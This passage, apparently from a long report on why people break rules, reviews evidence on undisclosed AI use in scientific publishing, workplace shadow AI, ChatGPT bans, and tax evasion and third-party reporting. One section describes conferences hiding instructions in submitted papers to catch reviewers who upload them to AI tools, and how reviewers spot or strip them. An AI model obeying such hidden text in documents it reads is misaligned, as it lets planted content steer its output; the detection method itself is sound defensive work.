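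The count of 76 is probably too low, because He and Bu searched only the methods and acknowledgements sections. Some journals ask for the statement just before the references, in a cover letter or on the submission form. Some of the missing disclosures were also never required, since a journal may exempt light polishing. He and Bu's method cannot distinguish such polishing from text that AI wrote. Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville whom Bradford interviewed for *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, wants publishers to drop exemptions for "light editing" because nobody can say where it ends. These problems could explain a several-fold gap between use and disclosure, but they are unlikely to explain a forty-fold one.

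He and Bu also did not know when each journal had introduced its policy. Some policies may have been only weeks old when He and Bu collected them, and a paper can take many months to go from submission to print, so much of the growth they measured at journals with a policy may have come before the policy. They warn that the rules may still have effects that their data were too early to show. Their full-text sample also overrepresents open-access publishers, whose articles were easier to obtain and had more AI-assisted writing than those of other publishers.

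Individual authors have an incentive not to disclose AI use. He and Bu suggest that authors fear editors and reviewers will doubt the originality of their work if they admit to it. An editor who suspects undisclosed AI use cannot prove it from polished prose alone. Glynn rejects the sympathetic explanation and calls non-disclosure a lie. Either way, a disclosure rule depends on authors volunteering information that could harm them and that nobody else can report.

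### A reviewer ban at ten cancer journals

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) went further than most publishers by prohibiting generative AI in peer review in 2023. Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector over 29,544 reviewer comments submitted to ten AACR journals from 2021 to 2024 for *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*. The detector falsely flagged only 4 of the 12,908 comments from before ChatGPT's release, so false alarms cannot explain the increase that followed.

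Detections fell in the last quarter of 2023, after the ban, but the study's abstract is inconsistent about how far. It describes a drop of more than 50% "from 46 to 34", which is a drop of 26%. Both figures could be right if the 50% referred to the share of comments flagged, but then the journals must have received about one and a half times as many comments as in the previous quarter. An error in the abstract is more likely, and it is safer to rely on the counts. With counts this small, the fall of 12 could also be due to chance.

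The dip did not last, whatever explains it. In 2024 the detector flagged 348 of 7,211 comments (4.8%), an average of 87 a quarter and well above the level before the ban. The increase might have been steeper without the rule, but the study had no comparison group of reviewers who were free to use AI. The flagged share of authors' abstracts at the same journals reached 23% in 2024. The lower rate among reviewers isn't good evidence that the ban worked either, because they may have less reason to polish text that only editors and authors will read.

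### Country restrictions in 2022 and 2023

Some early rules restricted access to ChatGPT by country. OpenAI did not offer it in China, Russia or Iran, and new users needed an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country. Bao and colleagues looked for signs of ChatGPT use in the abstracts of preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review. They compared papers whose authors were all in restricted countries with the rest.

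For the first ten weeks, when ChatGPT was the only major chatbot open to the public, there was no statistically significant difference in use between countries where it was available and those where it was not. Over the whole period to March 2024, use was higher where ChatGPT was unavailable, by 7.9 percentage points in biology and medicine and 2.2 points in computing, physics and related fields. In August 2023 the classifier detected ChatGPT use in about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from permitted countries. Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major legal alternative in China, opened to the general public only at the end of that month. Sellers had quickly begun offering ready-made accounts, foreign phone numbers and connections through other countries.

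The restrictions may have reduced use even where use was higher, because scientists who write in a second language have more to gain from a polishing tool and might otherwise have used it even more. Bao and colleagues addressed this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea, and again found no sign that restrictions had reduced use. This is a reasonable check, but these countries can differ in other ways, including how much pressure their scientists face to publish. The study also covers only one group of skilled and motivated users, at a time when OpenAI's blocking was looser than it became in July 2024.

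Italy's ban is a sharper test because it began and ended suddenly. The country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 over privacy concerns. Three weeks later, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that the output of Italian software developers had fallen by around 50% for two business days, then recovered as people found ways round the block. People still cite the paper for that figure, but its tables support a much narrower claim. The likelihood that a developer would publish a software release, a rare event, fell by 50%, and only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation. Broader measures of their activity showed no significant change.

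The economists then replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered over 36,000 developers instead of about 8,000 and found no significant overall effect of the ban on the amount or quality of output. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the days after the ban, perhaps because ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing them down. Experienced developers resolved slightly fewer reported problems.

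Neither version measured how many Italians kept using ChatGPT. Both found a jump in Google searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and in use of the anonymity network Tor, so some people were evading the block. But if losing ChatGPT explains the change among less experienced developers, some of them must have lost access. Many employers forbid such workarounds on company machines, and developers could still legally use other AI tools, including GitHub's coding assistant Copilot. The block also put pressure on OpenAI, which risked losing the Italian market. The company responded to the authority's concerns within a month, and the authority then lifted the ban.

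### Why the ICML ban had more effect

ICML's ban differed from the journals' rules in several ways that could explain its effect. Each reviewer had individually accepted the rule and saw a reminder of it on every assigned paper. ICML's *LLM Policy* also warned that a breach could lead the organisers to reject the reviewer's own submissions, and the conference had at least some means of detecting breaches. Authors who fail to disclose AI use at a typical journal don't face a comparable check or as large a sanction. Scientists in restricted countries had never agreed to the restriction and could pay to get around it.

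Consent and the threat of rejection do not always secure compliance. Authors in the NeurIPS position-paper track also attested that they were following the rules and risked losing their papers, yet the share of papers with the maximum Pangram score rose from 8.2% in 2025 to 28.2% in 2026. Compared with ICML's reviewers, they had more to gain from using AI, since it could write an entire paper for them, and they could not choose between a strict and a loose rule.

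The ICML experiment cannot separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the promise, because everyone under the ban faced both. Much of the compliance was probably voluntary. Reviewers could read that the hidden phrases existed and avoid them with a little care, so anyone determined to use AI could have done so at low risk. When Kim and colleagues asked reviewers why they had not used AI, 62% of those who answered mentioned the policy, and many of them also had their own objections, such as wanting to make the judgement themselves. By the definition used here, the ban was not enforceable, but it still reduced AI use among people who had no strong wish to break it.

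Nobody yet knows whether ICML's rejection of 497 papers in March 2026 will deter reviewers in future, because the annual conference has not completed another round of reviewing since. NeurIPS adopted the hidden-phrase method for its own reviewers later that year, but has not published how many it caught. Some of those reviewers noticed the hidden text at once, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). One found the same instruction in all four papers she had to review. Another found it by converting PDFs into Word documents, and at first recommended rejecting a paper because he thought its authors had planted it. If reviewers learn to remove the instructions before they upload a paper, the same penalty will apply only to those who forget.

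## Why workers break AI rules and what lowers the rate

Workers who break an AI rule often risk little more than a warning, and many do not know what the rule says. Approved tools draw people away from forbidden ones but don't end rule-breaking. AI use is growing so fast that the number of workers using personal accounts can rise even as their share falls. The evidence on bans is thinner, but it suggests that a ban stops some people and drives others to their own phones and laptops.

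### Time saved and pressure to keep up

The best figures on what workers gain from AI come from a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*). It covered eleven occupations where chatbots are especially useful, such as marketing, law and teaching. Based on their answers, workers who had used a chatbot for work saved an average of about 3% of their working hours. Teachers saved 0.7% and marketing professionals 6.1%.

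Three per cent of a 40-hour week is 72 minutes. At $40 an hour, that is worth $48, slightly less than the $50 expected penalty in the earlier invented example of the deterrence formula. An average user facing that penalty would have no reason to break the rule. A marketing professional, who saves about $98 worth of time, would need some scruples to follow it. AI has improved a lot since 2024, so the savings are probably larger now.

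But employees rarely keep the saved time for themselves. Of the Danish users who saved time, 85% spent some of it on other work, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Humlum and Vestergaard also matched the survey to official pay records and found no effect on earnings, ruling out an average change of more than 2%. Many employees probably benefit from breaking a rule because it lets them keep up with their work. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025) quotes a product manager who described the choice as "evolve or die". For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed managers at 27 Australian energy, water and communications companies and public bodies. The managers blamed unapproved use on deadlines, slow approval of official tools and old internal systems, including databases set up in the 1980s.

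Freelancers keep more of the gain from using AI, since many are paid by the job. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (Hwang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) interviewed and surveyed freelancers and clients. About 79% of the freelancers used AI, and some feared losing work to cheaper competitors overseas if they didn't. Most of this use broke no rule, because 81% of clients encouraged AI in some form and only 14% discouraged it entirely.

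### Frequent detection, mild sanctions

Many employers are poorly equipped to detect rule-breaking. IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, cited in *Detecting Shadow AI*, found that only 37% of organisations had policies to manage AI or detect its unapproved use. Yet one of the Australian operators recorded more than 1,300 alerts in a month from software that detects sensitive data leaving the organisation. Several operators treated such incidents as a reason to train staff, and one manager said they preferred "to monitor, to understand, to educate, and respond". Workers can therefore face almost no punishment even when a company network makes detection likely.

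PagerDuty's survey of office staff at large companies suggests that employers are stricter. In it, 48% of rule-breakers reported formal consequences, and Janke gives a figure of 53% for informal feedback. Even if the 48% is not an overestimate, rule-breaking could still be widespread. If the chance of a sanction is about 1.25% a week, a worker who uses a forbidden tool every week for a year has a 48% chance of at least one. If a formal warning harms the worker as much as losing $1,000, the expected penalty is $12.50 a week, about a quarter of the value of the average Danish user's saved time at $40 an hour.

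The 48% also doesn't prove that sanctions fail. PagerDuty counted anyone who had ever broken the rules as they understood them, so some of these workers may have stopped after the warning. To find out whether punishment deters, researchers would have to follow the same workers over time or compare similar firms that punish differently.

People may keep using AI even when they expect others to notice, as Hwang and colleagues' study of freelancers shows. Nearly two-thirds of the freelancers believed that clients could usually recognise AI use from the work itself. Clients were much less confident, and the freelance platforms gave them no detection tools. Many freelancers took a client's silence as consent. They thought that the worst likely outcome was a cancelled contract or a refund, and that few clients objected strongly enough to demand one. One concluded that "the pros of using it (AI)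 just outweigh the cons so much". In terms of the deterrence formula, these freelancers thought detection was likely but expected the sanction to be small.

### Fairness, excuses and the compliance budget

The psychologist Tom Tyler argued in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people obey mainly because they see an authority as legitimate, and less because they fear punishment. He interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and about half of them again a year later. Those who saw the police and courts as legitimate reported breaking fewer laws. How legitimate people considered these authorities depended heavily on whether the authorities had treated them fairly, even when the outcome went against them. Tyler and Steven Blader later found a similar pattern among employees. Whether employees saw their employer's rules as legitimate predicted compliance better than the prospect of rewards or penalties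 did.

Applying rules consistently is a large part of fair procedure, but 81% of office staff in PagerDuty's survey said that AI rules applied differently to leaders than to other staff. Among senior leaders, 78% agreed. Interviews by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues give this belief some support. The managers they interviewed said that managers and system administrators also used AI without approval, and one admitted to preparing a technical report with an unapproved tool. Staff also took executives' enthusiasm for AI as permission to experiment. In the formula, unfairness lowers *m*, the guilt and damage to reputation that come from breaking a rule. But a survey taken at a single moment cannot show that the belief leads to rule-breaking, because some people may adopt it afterwards to justify having broken the rules.

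Criminologists have studied such justifications since 1957, when Gresham Sykes and David Matza proposed that most offenders accept ordinary moral rules but use excuses to set them aside. Offenders may deny that they were responsible, that anyone was hurt or that the victim deserves sympathy. They may also attack their accusers or appeal to a higher loyalty, and later researchers added the excuse of necessity. Mikko Siponen and Anthony Vance applied the theory to workplace computer security in *Neutralization* (2010). They gave employees scenarios in which someone broke a security policy and asked whether they would do the same. Employees who accepted the excuses were more likely to say yes, and once the researchers controlled for excuses, the threat of sanctions no longer predicted the answer. *Deterrence and Prevention-based Model to Mitigate Information Security Insider Threats in Organisations*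 (2019) gives the example of someone who justifies sharing a network password by saying that nobody will be harmed.

People who use AI offer similar excuses. For *It's OK Because*, Kim, Toyama and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 students and recorded more than 20 justifications for using AI in academic writing, including that copying AI-generated text harms no one. Some blind and low-vision software professionals had a stronger justification than most: they said they needed AI because their employers' other software was inaccessible to them.

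However, Siponen and Vance measured what people said they would do, and an excuse can come after a decision instead of causing it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites a review of five decades of research on these excuses, which concluded that they are common among offenders but that researchers still dispute whether they cause offending.

Inconvenience can also make workers less willing to comply. *The Compliance Budget* (Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham, 2008), which drew on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies, argues that staff will put up with a certain amount of time and effort spent on security rules for their employer's sake, but begin to cut corners once the total passes a limit. A ban on chatbots adds to the same total as password changes, training modules and locked-down laptops, so an employer might improve compliance with its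 AI policy by scrapping an unrelated rule that wastes people's time. The interviews suggest that such a limit exists but cannot establish where it lies or how much it varies between people.

Some workers are proud of hiding their AI use. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, interviewed 19 professionals and found that some saw removing the signs of AI from a document as proof of their own expertise. The researchers had excluded anyone whose employer prohibited AI, so these workers weren't evading a ban. But if the same attitude is common where employers require disclosure, guilt will do little to make workers disclose.

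### Workers who don't know the rule

None of this applies to workers who have never heard of the rule. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use*, Verì (2026) analysed interviews from a software company in which 65 employees answered a question about its AI policy. Forty-one knew of no policy, 18 knew of one but were unclear on the details, and 6 said they knew the policy and followed it. Frequent AI users were almost as likely as the rest to be unaware of a policy.

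Verì warns that these answers do not show whether a policy existed or whether anyone had broken it. They also cannot show how many employees deliberately ignored the rules, because none of the three answers offered was "I know the policy and don't follow it". Even with that option, such employees would probably not have confessed to the colleague interviewing them.

Hwang and colleagues separated misunderstanding from defiance more directly. They showed 100 freelancers real policies that clients had written, then asked what each policy allowed and how the freelancer would use AI under it. The two answers did not differ significantly, so the freelancers intended to do what they thought the policy permitted. But they often misread the policies, thinking that restrictive ones allowed more AI than the clients intended and that permissive ones allowed less. Policies that permitted AI for "minor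 tasks" were especially easy to misread. Freelancers considered drafting an email minor, while clients considered it major if the email was going to a customer. Clients also counted generating ideas as major, but many freelancers did not.

Unclear policies were partly to blame. Several included instructions to use "common sense" or avoid "sensitive topics" without explaining either, and some presented as bans on AI also listed permitted uses. Freelancers who had worked under an explicit AI policy before interpreted new ones more accurately, which suggests that people can learn to read them. However, survey answers about intentions are weak evidence of how people behave under a deadline. Many freelancers also said they would keep quiet if they had used AI despite a client's ban, because disclosure would only confirm the breach.

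Managers at the Australian operators likewise attributed most incidents to staff not knowing which information was sensitive or which tools their employer had approved. Sometimes a software supplier had switched on an AI feature in a program the organisation already used, so staff could begin using unassessed AI without installing anything. Managers who see only the incidents their monitoring catches may overestimate the share of innocent mistakes, because people who know they are breaking a rule have more reason to use their own devices.

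### Employer encouragement and bans

The Danish survey shows how much AI use depends on what employers do. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers of similar age, sex and experience in the same occupations.

| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot for work |
|---|---|
| No encouragement, company chatbot or training | 41% |
| Company chatbot only | 57% |
| Training only | 69% |
| Encouragement only | 76% |
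| All three | 93% |

Daily use rose from 7% in the first group to 28% in the last. Humlum and Vestergaard treat these comparisons as descriptive, because employers with enthusiastic staff may be more likely to encourage AI. But the pattern held when they allowed for firms' size, age and productivity and for workers' tasks.

The 41% does not measure use under a ban, because employers who took no initiative had not necessarily prohibited chatbots. Only about 6% of workers in the survey said their employer did. The group without initiatives also includes workers whose employers allowed AI or had no policy, and workers who did not know the policy. Workers under a ban can be only a small part of this group, so their rate of use could be far below 41% or somewhat above it.

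Direct evidence on bans comes from much smaller studies. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, five of the eight blind and low-vision software professionals whose employers had banned generative AI admitted to using it secretly. These workers benefit from AI more than most, so the proportion among other staff is probably lower. Another participant found it "a challenge resisting the urge" to use AI before their employer allowed some models, which suggests that the earlier restriction worked in that case.

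Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026), in *Chat First, Worry Later*, surveyed 224 Europeans who used ChatGPT for work, apparently in early 2024. They found no sign that restrictions, awareness measures and other types of policy differed in their effect on use. But everyone in the sample used ChatGPT, so the survey missed anyone whom a ban had kept from using it. The conference experiment described earlier, in which a ban on AI in peer review reduced AI-written text by about a fifth, is better evidence that a ban can change behaviour, although reviewers are not employees.

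People in organisations with a policy knew more about how ChatGPT stores and processes data, and they used it for a wider range of tasks. In organisations without a policy, people who worried about privacy used ChatGPT less, but this link was weaker where a policy existed. Some workers may assume that a policy means their employer has dealt with the risks, and so become less cautious themselves. If so, publishing guidelines could increase AI use even when the employer wants to reduce it.

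### Blocking, monitoring and training

Of the 27 Australian operators, 26 described unapproved use as common. The other reported none, and it had blocked unapproved tools soon after ChatGPT became popular. Blocking reduces the gain from using a forbidden tool by making it less convenient, and an early block may prevent people from forming the habit. At another operator, staff were already using ChatGPT when the policy arrived, and "the inertia of that has continued".

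One success out of 27 is weak evidence, particularly because blocking also makes the remaining use harder to see. Managers at other operators said staff could photograph a screen or switch to a personal phone, and one said anybody who denied having unapproved use was "probably dreaming". If an employer blocks every tool on its network and then finds no unapproved use there, staff may have stopped, or they may have switched to personal devices.

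Most organisations block only some tools. Netskope, which sells cloud security software, reports that 90% of organisations block at least one AI application and that the average organisation actively blocks ten. It considers blocking very effective because the number of AI applications it tracks rose from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, while the number used by the average organisation rose only from six to eight. That comparison proves little, since few workers would want more than a handful of the 1,600. Blocking the chatbot staff prefer and offering no replacement is a much harder test, because staff who lose an obscure application can easily use a better-known one.

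There is even less evidence on the effects of monitoring and training. Some Australian operators display a warning when staff open a public chatbot, and others use monitoring records to decide whom to talk to, but the interviews do not include rates of use before and after these measures. In *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations* (2025), managers generally thought training worked better than sending staff a policy document. That is plausible where people misunderstand the rules, as Hwang and colleagues' freelancers did. Training is less likely to change the behaviour of someone who understands a rule but has decided it isn't worth following. The courses at the Australian operators also rarely mentioned unapproved AI.

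### Whether an approved tool ends rule-breaking

Many employers hope that providing an approved chatbot will reduce shadow AI. Netskope has the clearest before-and-after figures, based on which accounts people used to reach AI services from monitored company systems. The data run from October 2024 to October 2025, according to TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026). Over that period, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share with company accounts rose from 25% to 62%. The share who used both rose from 4% to 9%.

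Such a large shift in a single year is hard to explain unless many workers are content with an approved tool once they have one. But the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled over the same period. An organisation that began with 100 users, 78 of them on personal accounts, would have ended with 300 users, about 141 of them on personal accounts. This calculation is rough because it combines averages across different organisations, but it suggests that most of the growth was in company accounts, while the number of people using personal ones did not fall. Netskope's figures also exclude AI use on private phones and include personal accounts that employers permit.

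The Australian interviews support the same conclusion. Many operators had supplied an approved assistant, most often Microsoft's Copilot, and managers believed that it reduced the risk. Unapproved use continued, especially where staff found the official tool less capable or harder to get. An approved tool reduces a worker's gain from breaking the rule only to the extent that it meets that worker's needs. One blind software professional could not use the version of ChatGPT his employer had built because it was inaccessible, so the employer had given him no permitted substitute for unapproved tools.

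Some operators tolerated unapproved tools until they could pay for an official one, and a few restricted public chatbots only after the replacement was ready. This order makes sense under the deterrence formula, because the approved tool reduces what staff gain by breaking the rule before the employer asks them to give up the old one. It also avoids a period in which staff must either break the rule or work without AI, which is when they have the most reason to evade it.

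Even a perfect substitute for a forbidden tool removes only the reason to use that tool. Workers can still paste in data they are not supposed to share, rely on answers without checking them, or fail to disclose that AI wrote a document. One Australian manager described staff using "approved technology with data they have approved access to" for purposes nobody had assessed. An employer that supplies a good chatbot and encourages people to use it will probably have fewer users of forbidden tools, but many more people will be subject to the rules on data, checking and disclosure.

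## Tax compliance and third-party reporting

Few employers know how many of their staff break AI rules, because their records show only the breaches they caught. Tax authorities know far more about how many taxpayers break the rules, because they can audit returns chosen at random and work out what each person should have declared. Such audits in the United States and Denmark found that people declare almost all of their wages but leave out much of the income that only they know about.

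### How tax authorities measure compliance

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) defines the "tax gap" as the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. It estimates part of the gap by auditing a random sample of returns, according to *Tax Gap* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Auditors miss some income, so the IRS adds an estimate of the amount missed. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) puts the tax owed for 2022 at about $4.6 trillion, of which taxpayers paid 85% on time. The other $696 billion was the tax gap, and the IRS expected to receive about $90 billion of it eventually.

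The IRS calls the 85% the "voluntary compliance rate", but it includes tax that employers deducted from wages before workers received them. Those workers had no chance to keep the money, so the rate is a poor measure of how many people would pay if they could get away with not paying.

Only part of the tax gap is rule-breaking. About $94 billion of it is tax that people declared on time but paid late or not at all, and honest mistakes account for some of the rest. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates that fraud, which requires wilful misrepresentation, costs the federal government between $116 billion and $304 billion a year, or roughly 2% to 6% of the tax owed. Even the higher figure is less than half the tax gap.

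The American data are also getting old. The 2022 projection assumes that people misreport income at the same rates as in 2014–2016, the last years with completed random audits, so the steady 85% is largely an assumption. Barry Johnson, a former chief data officer of the IRS, complains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the agency has not published the update due in autumn 2025. It was still missing in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. The delay matters because the IRS started 30% fewer audits of individuals in the 2025 fiscal year than the year before, as CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025* reports, and nobody outside the agency can yet tell whether taxpayers responded.

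### The Allingham and Sandmo model

Four years after Becker's paper on crime, the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published *Income Tax Evasion* (1972), which became the standard model of the subject. Looking back on it later in *An Evasive Topic*, Sandmo compares the taxpayer to an investor choosing between a safe asset and a risky one. Declared income is the safe asset because the taxpayer knows exactly how much tax is due on it, while undeclared income is the risky one.

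Suppose a taxpayer earns W, pays tax at a rate t and hides an amount e. With probability p the authority finds out and charges a penalty rate θ on the hidden amount instead of the ordinary tax. The taxpayer then keeps

(1 − t)W + te if the authority does not find out, or

(1 − t)W − (θ − t)e if it does.

Each hidden dollar saves t for certain and costs θ with probability p, so hiding income pays on average when

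t > p × θ

This is the earlier deterrence formula without the term for conscience, applied to an offender who loses the gain when caught. The condition for hiding anything at all is the same for cautious and reckless people, because the risk on a very small hidden sum is negligible. Caution affects only how much a person hides. In the model, people hide less when the chance of detection or the penalty rises. A higher tax rate could raise or lower evasion, because each hidden dollar saves more tax but the taxpayer is also poorer and so less willing to gamble.

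The model seems to predict far too much evasion. It implies that almost everybody would cheat, but people pay most of the tax they owe. If the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, hiding some income pays whenever the chance of detection is below one half. Sandmo puts realistic audit rates well below 10%. In the United States, the IRS had examined only 0.36% of individual returns for the tax years 2015 to 2023, according to the website Big Ideas for Small Business. At that audit rate, with a tax rate of 30% and a penalty rate of 60%, someone who hides $1,000 saves $300 and faces an expected penalty of about $2.

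Economists have offered several explanations for why people comply even when audits are rare. People may greatly overestimate the chance of an audit, and Sandmo mentions survey evidence that they do. They may also fear the stigma of being caught or feel bad about cheating. Sandmo shows that a guilty conscience, part of m in the earlier formula, works like an additional tax on evasion. A less psychological explanation, also from Sandmo, is that employers in most Western countries report wages directly to the tax authority, so the chance of detecting an employee who understates a salary is close to 100%, however rare audits are.

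### The Danish audit experiment

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues tested that answer with the Danish tax authority in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (2011). They drew a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent randomly chosen people in both halves a letter threatening an audit. Some letters said that an audit was certain, and others said that half of the recipients would face one.

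The first round of audits found that people had failed to declare about 0.3% of the income that employers, banks and other third parties reported, but around 40% of the income that no third party reported. Third parties reported roughly 95% of all income, so the overall evasion rate was about 2%. Even thorough auditors struggle to find income from undeclared cash jobs, so the 40% figure was probably an underestimate.

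These results suggest that the mistake in the original puzzle was using a single probability of detection for each taxpayer. A Dane might earn a salary of 500,000 kroner and another 20,000 from odd jobs. If she understates her salary, the tax authority's computers will flag the mismatch with her employer's report. If she leaves out the odd jobs, only an audit is likely to reveal them. Even with no scruples, she would declare her whole salary and none of the odd jobs, which is 96% of her income.

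Results from the second year support this reading. Both an earlier audit and a threatening letter led people to declare more self-reported income, but neither changed how much third-party-reported income they declared, presumably because they were already declaring nearly all of it. The researchers also used jumps in Danish tax rates to test whether higher rates increase evasion, a question the 1972 model had left open. They found that higher rates slightly increased evasion of self-reported income.

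### Misreporting by type of income in the United States

The IRS groups income by how much information third parties report about it. The misreporting rates in the table below come from the 2014–2016 audits, and the dollar amounts are the projections for 2022.

| What outsiders report | Main examples | Share misreported | Tax lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everything, and the payer withholds tax | Wages and salaries | 1% | $9 billion |
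| Nearly everything, without withholding | Pensions, interest, dividends | 6% | $22 billion |
| Some of it | Partnership income, capital gains | 15% | $71 billion |
| Little or nothing | Profits of sole proprietors, rents, farm income | 55% | $179 billion |

Sole proprietors, who run businesses in their own names, account for $117 billion of the last figure. That is thirteen times the tax lost on wages, although Americans earn far more in wages than in sole-proprietor profits.

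The 55% mostly measures misreported profit, not the share of sales that traders hide, and a trader can shrink profit either by hiding sales or by inventing costs. A decorator with sales of $100,000 and costs of $60,000 should declare a profit of $40,000. Leaving out $22,000 of sales, a little over a fifth, would misreport 55% of that profit. In the group with the 6% figure, nearly half of the lost tax comes from Social Security benefits. The government knows what it paid each pensioner, but how much of it is taxable depends on the pensioner's other income, so some of those errors are probably arithmetic mistakes or the result of hiding other income.

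Matching also explains why the audit rate is a poor guide to the risk a taxpayer faces. In the 2025 fiscal year the IRS closed 497,621 audits, but it closed 987,460 cases in which its computers had found a mismatch between a return and an outside report, according to the IRS's *Compliance presence*. It closed another 592,773 cases by using such reports to prepare returns for people who had not filed. The mismatch cases led to only $5.9 billion in additional assessments, while auditors recommended $26.8 billion in additional tax. This must be partly because few people try to hide income they know the IRS can see.

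Comparing income types cannot prove that reporting makes people honest, because sole proprietors face harder tax rules than employees do, and people who want to cheat may choose to work for themselves. A change in the rules for the same taxpayers is better evidence. For the 1987 tax year, the IRS began to require a Social Security number for each dependent child aged five or over claimed on a return, where previously a name had been enough. Several million dependents disappeared from tax returns that year. Some of them may have been real children whose parents had not obtained a number in time, but Sara LaLumia and James Sallee conclude in *The Value of Honesty* (2013) that many filers had been cheating. The new rule required each claim to match a record that the taxpayer did not control, and Congress had not needed to raise the penalty.

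### Letters that threaten or appeal

In 1995 Minnesota's tax department told 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers by letter that it would closely examine their next returns. Joel Slemrod, Marsha Blumenthal and Charles Christian found in *Taxpayer Response to an Increased Probability of Audit* (2001) that people on low and middle incomes then reported more income than a comparison group did. The increase was larger among those with business or farm income, who had more opportunity to cheat. People on high incomes reported less than the comparison group. The economists suggest that wealthy taxpayers with professional advisers treat an audit as a negotiation and start with a low offer. The department also sent other taxpayers one of two moral appeals, about the services taxes pay for or about how many people comply, but neither had much effect.

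Appeals have worked better on people who are merely late. Britain's tax authority wrote to people who had declared their tax but not yet paid it, and *The Behavioralist as Tax Collector* (Hallsworth, List and colleagues, 2017) compares several versions of the letter. The most effective version said that nine in ten people paid on time and that the recipient was in the small minority who had not. It raised the share who paid within about three weeks by 5.1 percentage points compared with the standard letter. Because these people had already declared what they owed, the letter could speed up payment but could not make their declarations more honest.

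Armenak Antinyan and Zareh Asatryan combined dozens of such trials in *Nudging for Tax Compliance*. On average, a plain reminder raised the share of people who complied by 2.7 percentage points, from about a quarter. Reminders that also appealed to fairness, duty or social norms raised it by 1.4 points more than a plain reminder, and those that warned about enforcement raised it by 3.2 points more. Letters are cheap enough to make even these gains worthwhile. But the gains are small compared with the gap in compliance between wages and sole proprietors' profits, and the trials mostly measured short-term effects.

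### Tax morale

Many economists and psychologists think this focus on enforcement overlooks people's reasons for paying tax other than fear of a penalty. In *Tax Morale* (2014), Erzo Luttmer and Monica Singhal include among these reasons a sense of duty, a wish to repay the state for its services, the example of neighbours and a national culture of honesty or evasion. Tyler's finding that people obey authorities they see as fair belongs to the same tradition. So does the "slippery slope" framework of Erich Kirchler, Erik Hoelzl and Ingrid Wahl (2008), in which a state can obtain compliance through power or through trust. In their account, heavy-handed audits of honest taxpayers can reduce trust, which the state then has to make up for with more audits.

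The clearest evidence that some people pay tax out of a sense of duty comes from a local church tax in Germany. Members legally owed it, but the church did nothing to enforce it. Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues report in *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance* (2016) that about a fifth of members paid at least what they owed anyway. When the researchers arranged for letters announcing some enforcement, more people paid, and there was no sign that the threat had weakened the sense of duty in those who would have paid without it. This suggests that enforcement does not drive out goodwill, at least when the threat is mild.

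Attitudes to government also affect how much people declare of the income that third parties don't report. *Political Alignment, Attitudes toward Government, and Tax Evasion* (Cullen, Turner and Washington, 2021) examines American counties when the presidency changed parties. People reported more of the kinds of income that are easy to hide when the new president's party was the one most local voters supported. LaLumia and Sallee's missing children also support the moral view as much as the other view. Before 1987, anyone could have claimed an invented child with little risk and a worthwhile saving, but the great majority of taxpayers did not.

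Third-party reporting explains why the same person declares a salary in full but leaves out income from odd jobs, a difference that a general attitude to paying tax can't explain. Morale explains why people declare any of the income that nobody else reports, and why the amount can change when the penalties haven't. Reporting has a much larger effect than morale. In the German case, where the authority could rely only on goodwill, four-fifths of the people bound by the rule broke it. That tax was small and members may have seen it as close to a donation, so the proportion may not apply to other rules. Still, the case shows that most people won't necessarily follow a rule just because it is the law.

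### Where third-party reporting fails

A report is useful only if the person making it has some reason to tell the truth. An employer and a worker can both gain if the employer pays part of the wage in cash and reports only the rest. In *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (2016), Henrik Kleven, Claus Kreiner and Emmanuel Saez explain why large firms seldom do this. Such firms need accurate books to run the business, many employees can see those books, and any of them might tell the tax authority, by accident or after a quarrel. If each employee had a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, a firm with five employees would have about a 5% chance of exposure, and a firm with 500 would have more than a 99% chance. When a householder pays a plumber in cash for a discount, only the plumber is in a position to expose the householder.

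Value added tax depends on a similar conflict of interest. A business wants invoices for its supplies so that it can reclaim the tax, and those invoices are evidence against a seller who hides the sale. Consumers cannot reclaim the tax, so they don't have this reason to ask for an invoice. Dina Pomeranz's *No Taxation without Information* (2015) reports an experiment in which the Chilean tax authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly selected firms. As expected, the letters had a much larger effect on declared sales to consumers than on sales between firms, where invoices already made evasion difficult.

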